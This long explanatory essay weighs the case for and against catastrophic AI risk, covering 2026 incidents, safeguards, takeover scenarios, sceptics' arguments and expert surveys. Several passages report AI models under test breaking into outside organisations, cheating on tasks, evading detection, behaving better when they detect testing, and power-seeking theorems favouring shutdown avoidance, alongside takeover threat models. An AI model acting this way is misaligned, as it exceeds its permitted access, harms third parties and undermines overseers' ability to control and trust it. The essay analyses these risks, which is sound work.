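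Some people seem to want to use AI to cause worse harm. Anthropic disclosed in its September 2026 threat report that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, as Veiga reported. The blocked attempts don't show that anyone has succeeded, and the company can't count attempts it failed to notice. It has since put stronger limits on biological research in its latest models.

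Systems can also act against instructions without any malicious user. Several companies discovered this in the summer of 2026:

- In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A combination of its models had got into the company's servers, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident".
- Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. They were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.
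- In early August Meta reported that one of its models had found a way past another company's security.

Martin's September article adds Google to the list and notes that most of the models broke in using basic methods. The only reported harm was the break-ins themselves, so these incidents were near misses that could have caused serious harm.

Observers pointed out that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Testers often do this deliberately, as AISI did at Zero Energy, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The testers had not asked for attacks on outside organisations, although a critic can fairly say that a model that has had its refusals removed and been told to attack something is doing more or less what its testers asked. With the guardrails off, the boundary around the test was the main remaining protection,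 and it failed at several companies within a few weeks.

Government testers have also seen AI systems act without permission. AISI published an incident report about an agent that did so during one of its routine cyber tests. In September, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Even rare misbehaviour happens often when a system is widely used. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, the lowest in Gray Swan's tests, an AI would cheat on about 8,000 of a million similar tasks. Nearly all of those cases would be trivial, but a company running agents on this scale can't assume they all would be.

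### Safeguards that usually work

Safeguards are improving. OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. With the older model, at least one would almost always succeed. Real attempts are not independent, though, and persistence may backfire because OpenAI monitors accounts and gives stricter answers to those it considers high-risk. A single forbidden answer is also rarely enough to carry out an attack.

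Defenders of current practice can add that companies use several safeguards at once. Three independent layers that each stopped 90% of attempts would let through only 1 in 1,000. But people sometimes remove a layer, as they did before the summer break-ins, which leaves more for the others to stop. Safeguards can also fail in ways nobody planned for. Conitzer lists the details of those break-ins among several recent safety failures that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

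A company's layers of safeguards may stop working once it publishes a model's weights. The Decoder reported that open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the weakly defended cyber range that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April. A fixed-length test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

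AISI regards the delay as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. If the seven-month gap also holds for harder targets, by about mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy. Developers could prevent this, but only if every developer able to build such a model chose not to publish it.

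### Whether defences would contain the damage

When safeguards on the AI fail, society depends on its ordinary defences, which vary widely in quality. The US cybersecurity agency CISA staged attacks on two organisations and got initial access to both. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reported that a water facility quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Two organisations are too few to generalise from, but the water facility's success shows that a break-in doesn't inevitably lead to disaster.

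AI helps defenders as well as attackers. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and Horne still expected the number of incidents to rise sharply (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

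His colleague Dave Chismon thinks AI will favour attackers, at least in the short term. An attacker can run an agent on a network and accept that it may break something, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own systems. Chismon does not think automated defences are mature enough to rely on.

The NCSC says the tools used in current attacks are "noisy", which helps defenders detect them, though later versions may be stealthier. Irregular's tests suggest that stealth is improving slowly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

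Some defences work but take years to put in place. The post-quantum standards already solve the cryptographic weaknesses, but organisations all over the world have to switch to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now and have moved the date to the first half of 2027. Poorer and slower organisations will take longer. If somebody else discovers the same weaknesses in the meantime, they may be able to read messages they recorded years ago.

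So far, this evidence supports a chain of events that ends in severe disruption. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Nobody has observed anything close to that. Critics of these scenarios mainly dispute whether a disruption could grow into a catastrophe and whether people could recover from it.

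### A catastrophe without an attack

Critch and Russell describe a slower route to catastrophe than a cyberattack, with no attack for defenders to fight. Their story begins with software that takes over managers' jobs. Life improves at first, as goods become cheaper and many people who lose their jobs get generous payments.

The automated companies then trade more and more with each other, until together they cover materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing and can operate without input from anyone else. Critch and Russell call this a "production web". Auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards are unsure whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen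 begin to run out. At best, people shut the web down and endure decades of hardship, and at worst they die out.

Critch and Russell summarise the story in four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it benefits its users.
2. Institutions gradually hand over control to it. Competition rewards speed, and fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies.
3. People cannot agree on when, or how much, to slow down or stop.
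4. Once the automated companies can supply each other, they have no commercial reason to protect people, and eventually they do harm.

AI is already spreading because people find it useful. Given the race between companies, it is reasonable to infer a gradual loss of control, and the disputes of 2026 over who may stop a model suggest that agreeing to slow down would be hard. The closed loop, in which the industry no longer needs people, is conjecture. Companies have human owners, governments can seize property and cut off electricity, and an industry that stopped serving people would make powerful enemies long before it could do without human help.

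Critch and Russell answer with comparisons from nature. Algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater, sometimes poison nearby animals that they don't depend on. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest other food and end up guarding the trees. The ants are the better comparison, because a society that can no longer feed itself without automated companies might hesitate to shut them down even if it had the legal power. But the comparison shows only that dependence can arise, not that people would fail to notice it for so long.

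In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a more general account of slow risk. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a *decisive* risk, which is a single overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* risk, which builds up from smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption. Each smaller harm weakens society a little, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. This can happen without a self-sufficient industry, as long as the harms keep arriving faster than people can repair the damage.

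### Several threats at once

Bales argues that threats from AI could combine into a polycrisis, a set of crises that make each other worse. His argument rests on three claims: that AI will cause several different harms, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe.

He reaches this conclusion without the assumptions that skeptics of AI catastrophe most often reject. In his starting scenario, AI becomes more capable and more widely used, but no single country or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system seeks unlimited power. The harms he considers are fairly ordinary, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and growing inequality.

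Bales describes four ways such harms could weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in stopping it. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. A government weakened in these ways would handle the next cyberattack worse, even if the attack were no more sophisticated than earlier ones.

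The same reasoning makes a takeover by AI more plausible. In a polycrisis, an AI system would face a divided society that may already have handed it a good deal of power, so it would need less ability to take over and would risk less by trying. This weakens the objection that no AI system will be capable enough to defeat a functioning society, or ambitious enough to try. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1% in a healthy society and 5% in a badly weakened one, and there is a 20% chance that society will be badly weakened. The overall chance is then 1.8%, nearly twice the estimate for a healthy society alone.

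Bales also thinks his work and Kasirzadeh's support each other, because they reach similar concerns from different evidence. This agreement is some evidence for those concerns, but weaker than agreement between independent experiments would be, since both philosophers are reasoning about a future nobody has seen.

Interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents later ones, and a series of crises might make people warier of giving AI more power. Bales admits both possibilities, but he deliberately focuses on how things could go badly and leaves out most of the ways AI might strengthen society. He therefore argues well that the combination is dangerous if it occurs, but he says little about how likely it is and does not claim to show that a polycrisis is more likely than not.

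### When a small chance is enough

People routinely take precautions against events that probably won't happen. Whether a precaution makes sense depends on how likely and how large the harm is, how much the precaution would reduce the risk, and what it would cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, and a $10 billion safety programme would cut that chance by a tenth, to 0.9%. On average the programme would save 10,000 lives, at $1 million each. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the programme would be a bargain by their standards, even though there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe would happen without it.

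If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the same programme would save 100 lives on average, at $100 million each, and the money would do more good elsewhere. If saving a life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth its cost when the chance is above 1 in 1,000. That probability is the programme's action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking.

Critics suspect that this argument would work with any probability, however absurd, if the stakes were high enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal always chooses the option with the highest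 expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

Some arguments about AI do work like this. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is only one in a billion, but extinction would also prevent the lives of ten quadrillion people who might otherwise be born. If those lives count, the $10 billion programme would save a million lives on average, at $10,000 each. It would still break even, at $10 million per life, if the chance were one in a trillion. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, so no evidence could settle the matter. The same arithmetic could also justify rushing to build AI, in case it prevents some other extinction, so the conclusion depends on which side imagines the larger number.

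The case for ordinary precaution doesn't depend on any of this. The first calculation included only people who could die in the catastrophe, and it used a probability that evidence can raise or lower. If defenders routinely stopped AI attackers, and models stayed within their limits even in the hardest tests, the estimate might fall below 1 in 1,000, and the programme would no longer be worth its cost. Anyone who makes the argument should be able to name results that would change their mind.

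The 1% in the example is invented, and experts' estimates differ widely. But unlike the mugger's promise, several of the links have already occurred on a small scale, so a figure like one in a billion for a catastrophe is hard to defend. There is much more room for doubt about extinction, which requires further steps that nobody has observed.

Precaution can also lead to deaths. If the safety programme delayed medical advances that would have saved 20,000 people, it would do more harm than good at a 1% chance of catastrophe. Justifying a halt to all advanced AI therefore requires a much higher probability of catastrophe, or a much larger harm, than justifying the replacement of vulnerable cryptography. Bales asks for less than either measure. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who investigate how a mission could fail without first proving that it will, and he leaves open whether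 the risk of a polycrisis calls for anything beyond further study. Study takes few resources, so even a small chance of a polycrisis is enough to justify it.

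## The case that catastrophic scenarios are speculative

Critics of the case for precaution seldom mind a cheap study. They object when someone uses a possible catastrophe to justify delays, bans or public alarm. They often dismiss such scenarios as speculative, meaning that at least one step rests on conjecture, but behind that word lie five different objections:

- *AI is a normal technology.* It will spread slowly, as electricity did, and people will have time to adapt.
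- *The argument has gaps.* A capable system need not seek power, and one that seeks power need not get it.
- *Extinction is physically difficult.* Killing every human being is much harder than killing a great many.
- *Talk of catastrophe is a distraction.* It draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.
- *The warnings are self-serving.* They help AI companies raise money, or they promote an ideology.

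Only three of the five claims can show that a catastrophe is unlikely, because the other two, about distraction and self-interest, could be true even if a catastrophe were certain.

### How quickly AI will spread

The comparison with electricity comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can keep it under control without drastic policies.

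Their main reason is that a new capability has little effect until people use it. Companies have to build products around it, customers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Although 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

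Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which did not help doctors who had not yet spotted the illness.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence alone achieves less than people fear, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they would use ordinary engineering to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Operators can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, and install switches that halt it automatically. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own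 interests.

They apply this to a thought experiment in which an AI system takes over the world to make paperclips. They argue that the system would have had to work reliably on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it control of a factory. If it controlled a robot that stole paperclips from a shop, for example, the robot's owner would shut it down. However, a more capable system might hide its aims until it had enough power to act on them. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider this an engineering problem that developers can test for.

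"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then all but ruled out an impact that year. The paper doesn't count nuclear war as speculative, because no observation made today could settle whether it will happen. It does count catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims that nobody intended, as speculative.

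They recommend preparing for such risks by building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. Their proposed measures include early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and better defences. They oppose bans on open-weight models and licences to build powerful AI, arguing that these would concentrate AI in a few hands and that a single breach would defeat them. They admit that promoting competition and open models, which they also recommend, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong about the future.

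### Whether speculative risks can wait

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect much faster change, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but many doctors had started asking ChatGPT, and in one study 76% used it for clinical decisions. The forecasters also think that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users. Laboratories are lightly regulated and good at using AI, so caution in hospitals would not stop them from using it to build better AI.

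The forecasters see no reason why human performance should be the limit in forecasting or persuasion. Researchers identified "superforecasters" who did better than the professional pundits people might have thought unbeatable in 1980, and teams of superforecasters did better still.

The AI Futures Project's most important objection is to treating speculative risks as a separate category. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. As with AI, facts that nobody knows yet could settle the question, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon. The project concedes that the chance of AI catastrophe is harder to estimate, but considers this a difference of degree.

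Even if the category made sense, the forecasters say, giving it low priority would be a mistake. In early March 2020 the conditions for a pandemic were already visible, but some people doubted that COVID would become a global disaster because that depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as well abroad as it had in Wuhan. The forecasters acknowledge that other scares came to nothing, including one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and object only to treating deep uncertainty as evidence of safety.

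They are right about this, although the asteroid example contains a useful distinction. Suppose a new kind of AI system has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk of disaster is 2%. Suppose another system has a 2% risk that everybody agrees on. If people have to decide today, a precaution that halves the risk is worth the same in both cases. If they can wait, research is much more valuable in the first case, because it will probably show that nobody needs the precaution.

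Waiting was reasonable for the asteroid YR4 because observing it didn't make an impact more likely. But with AI, researchers may be unable to learn how a much more capable system behaves until somebody builds one.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The forecasters acknowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor never say governments should ignore speculative risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor want reducing uncertainty to be a main goal of policy. The two sides still disagree about whether a government may restrict AI before the uncertainty is resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

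### What the sceptics changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He largely agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs and growth but thought the dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026.

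Slow adoption of AI does not protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can start using it immediately even though a company may need years to reorganise around it. The danger depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Narayanan and Kapoor find some hope for defenders in history. Programs that anyone can download have for years outperformed unaided people at finding software flaws. Defenders gained a lot from these tools because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

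They think withholding powerful models would gain a few months at most, since open models are not far behind. They would rather work on resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, which is a serious problem for their position because resilience measures don't protect anyone until someone funds them.

The break-ins of summer 2026, when AI models under test attacked outside organisations, led to a bigger revision. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) blames OpenAI for inadequate precautions and says known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

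They have also become less confident that AI can be controlled. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without first making its aims safe did not "even seem particularly hard". A year later, they describe control as an unsolved problem and say companies will manage more capable agents only by investing enough in it.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This last mistake is the most damaging to their original argument, which was that AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, so slow deployment gives society time to adapt. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released,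 and slow adoption cannot prevent accidents inside a laboratory.

They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is dangerous in every way at once. They would identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. This is a sensible way to set priorities, though it could miss a danger nobody has listed.

### From capability to catastrophe

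An escaped AI system would cause a catastrophe only if it also pursued something incompatible with human survival or human control, and succeeded.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions several steps in this argument. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he doubts that AI systems could improve themselves explosively, because good ideas tend to get harder to find and one slow part of a process can hold up all the others.

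In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad examines mathematical results that appear to show that capable agents will usually seek power, whatever their goals. In a toy example, an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a choice of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the right door is the better choice three times out of four. By the same reasoning, letting people switch it off would leave an agent with fewer outcomes to choose from, so most goals would favour avoiding shutdown.

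Thorstad argues that such results do not establish that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. The toy example shows why that inference is a big leap. Training shapes an AI system's goals rather than assigning them at random, and preferring a corridor to a dead end is very different from taking over a society.

Other critics emphasise that people would have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. It is reassuring only if problems are visible at the checkpoints and somebody is willing to act on them. Competition makes people less willing to stop, and models that can detect when they are being tested may behave better at a checkpoint than afterwards.

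The unreliability of AI agents is another obstacle to a takeover. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, points out that Waymo spent over a decade making its cars reliable before it offered fully driverless taxis to the public. AI agents, by contrast, have reached the public with impressive abilities but poor reliability. Skorburg thinks this gap between ability and reliability protects against a sudden takeover for now, but will eventually close.

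Small improvements in reliability could quickly remove the protection that compounding errors provide. If a plan has 100 steps and an agent has a 99% chance of completing each one, the whole plan succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better still.

The break-ins support both sides. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, October 2026) rejects talk of rebellion but accepts that AI systems still pose risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information about a test, a far more modest aim than power, but the attack shows that an AI system can do serious wrong in pursuit of a trivial goal.

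These gaps are a good reason to doubt that an AI takeover is nearly certain. They are a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk of misuse, because a human attacker supplies the motive.

### Killing everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the research organisation RAND examined how AI could physically cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate overheating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases.

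People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, which makes them hard to wipe out. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer and colleagues thought a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone. They could not rule out extinction through disease or overheating of the planet, but thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about.

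To cause human extinction deliberately, an AI system would have to adopt that objective, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help or avoid their notice, and keep itself running after its human maintainers had died. Most ways of doing this would also take a long time, which would give people a chance to notice and respond.

This is a strong argument against treating extinction as the natural result of any loss of control. It is much less reassuring about smaller catastrophes. A disease that killed one person in ten would not put humanity in danger of extinction, but it would kill 800 million people. The argument also doesn't apply to a permanent loss of human control.

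Many sceptics accept this. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, though he says none of them involves a "digital demon" that kills everybody. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worries about cheap AI-powered attacks on fragile infrastructure, but not about a rogue superintelligence. Anyone concerned mainly with society-scale harm could agree with both.

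Supporters of the extinction argument may reply that a far more capable system could find a method nobody has thought of. This is possible, since Vermeer and colleagues could only examine known methods. But nobody can describe how such a method would work, so by the standard in this debate the scenario is not yet plausible.

### Whether the warnings crowd out other harms

Public attention and government budgets are limited. If talk of extinction dominates the news, the argument goes, fewer people will care about biased hiring software or mass surveillance.

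Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks.

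The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe in any case. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that worry about one danger displaces worry about another.

However, the experiments measured what individuals said shortly after reading a few headlines, so they cannot show what years of such coverage would do. They also cannot show how editors fill their pages, how foundations award grants or how legislators use their time. One concern is most likely to displace another in these decisions because space, money and time are limited, whereas a person can worry about two things at once.

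Research funding may be a better example of distraction. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that safety research concentrated on what models could do and neglected how attackers use them. Research on how attackers use models would help prevent both everyday crime and catastrophes.

The latest wave of alarm may have helped politically. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, finds it frustrating but credits it with getting more lawmakers to take regulation seriously. Whether regulation addresses present harms will depend on what it covers. An audit requirement could expose biased systems as well as dangerous ones, but a law that covered only extinction risk would not help a job applicant rejected by an algorithm.

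### Who benefits from fear

Houser mainly criticizes the companies. She argues that talk of AI's unprecedented power creates an awe that attracts funding, and that a slowdown might give certain companies an advantage. Duncan similarly accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology.

A person's motive for making a claim cannot make the claim false. If a man who sells fire extinguishers tells you that your kitchen is on fire, it is still worth looking, even though he may want a sale. As Duncan writes in one of his headings, "A reference check is not an ad hominem," and the man's motive matters more if you can't look and have to take his word for it.

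Outsiders can check some claims about AI much more easily than others. A government institute can test whether a released model can break into a simulated network, but a chief executive's forecast about an unreleased model is much harder to check. The speaker's interests deserve considerable weight in assessing such forecasts.

The same person may also deserve more trust on one subject than on another. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned about the risks of powerful AI but also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating those risks in a quasi-religious way and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. This suggests that he isn't trying to cause as much fear as possible, although sounding moderate may also be good for business. His warnings could be accurate even if his company's proposals for regulation favoured the company too much, as critics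 said of its leaked draft bill.

Some critics blame ideology instead. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the drive to build human-level AI grew out of related utopian movements with roots in eugenics. This history has little bearing on whether AI agents could disable a hospital, though it may explain why some people became interested in the subject, and it would be relevant to an argument that depended on the value of trillions of future lives.

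Sceptics have motives too. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Companies that sell AI also benefit when customers feel safe. If each side dismissed the other because of its motives, both could avoid examining the evidence.

People who resign to warn the public are harder to accuse of greed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put most of his family's wealth at risk. OpenAI later dropped the requirement, and Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project. Jacob Coxon, who put the chance of extinction at 10%, also gave up a well-paid job when he left Anthropic.

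Such sacrifices are good evidence that people believe what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. The most worried employees are the most likely to leave. If a company has 3,000 employees and the five most frightened resign, the public will hear mostly from those five. But not everyone who shares Coxon's fears has left. Houser, who mocks the estimate as a "prophecy", notes that a researcher still employed to work on the problem agrees with it.

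In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, his technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he later conceded. This suggests that insiders' warnings deserve more weight on what AI will be able to do than on how societies will respond.

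### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

The 2025 predictions have a mixed record, though by September 2026 some writers thought events had settled the argument. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, advised readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

The prediction of slow economic change has been fairly accurate so far. In May 2026 Thompson found average economic growth, American unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In November *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) described people's use of generative AI as so normal that it was boring. That description is an opinion rather than a measurement. National averages can also hide losses among smaller groups, such as young people looking for their first job.

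Adoption has been much faster in the AI industry than elsewhere, as the AI Futures Project expected. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

AI capabilities have improved extremely fast. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

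Narayanan and Kapoor said that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, so these results do not directly refute it. They had also warned that the easiest tasks to measure are the least like real professional work. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers and assumes a 50% success rate, which would be too low for a contractor to stay in work. But METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan saw "mounting evidence" that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods, though they criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system.

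Their September 2025 claim that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement looks much weaker now. By May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) had reluctantly concluded that AI research was on course to be fully automated. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which are a large part of AI research. In July, Narayanan said people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, and that his framework is correct "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern.

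He still doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but does not expect this to cause a sudden takeoff. Nothing in 2026 has shown that prediction wrong.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to score because it is only about persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence that AI can change opinions or raise money for charity doesn't settle it, since people often give to charity willingly.

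The sceptics were most clearly wrong to trust companies, as they acknowledge. They have a better case for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while AI systems are still too weak to do great harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents in the 2026 incidents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and that the public reacted fiercely. The hypothesis fits every publicly known incident so far, but those incidents would not include one in which an agent hid its actions well.

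## What to expect, and how far to trust the estimates

People ask experts for estimates when past events can't settle how dangerous a technology is. Surveys of AI researchers can seem to conflict because they ask different questions. In one large survey, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In another, taken less than a year earlier, between 41% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. These findings can both be right, because a researcher can see that much chance of catastrophe and still name something else as their main worry.

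### Two large surveys

The higher figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Each answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The share who put the chance at 10% or more was 47% when the question added no further conditions, 41% when it covered only the next 100 years, and 51% when it specified that people would lose control of AI systems.

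Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the 51% should not be higher than the 47%. Different people answered each version, so the four-point gap could be chance. But the added detail may also have raised the estimates, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment.

Other differences in wording mattered much more. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

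All the researchers also judged the long-run effects of machines that can do every task. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, but 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a University College London team that analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. The team asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers surveyed thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite.

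O'Donovan and colleagues read too much into survey answers when they conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 2023 survey suggests that many do. Its respondents rated eleven possible problems, and false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

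The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4.0% worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0% about people losing their power to act. Together, the three groups make up at most 8.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it required subjective judgement and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Even 8.4% is a small minority, so extinction is not what most researchers think about first.

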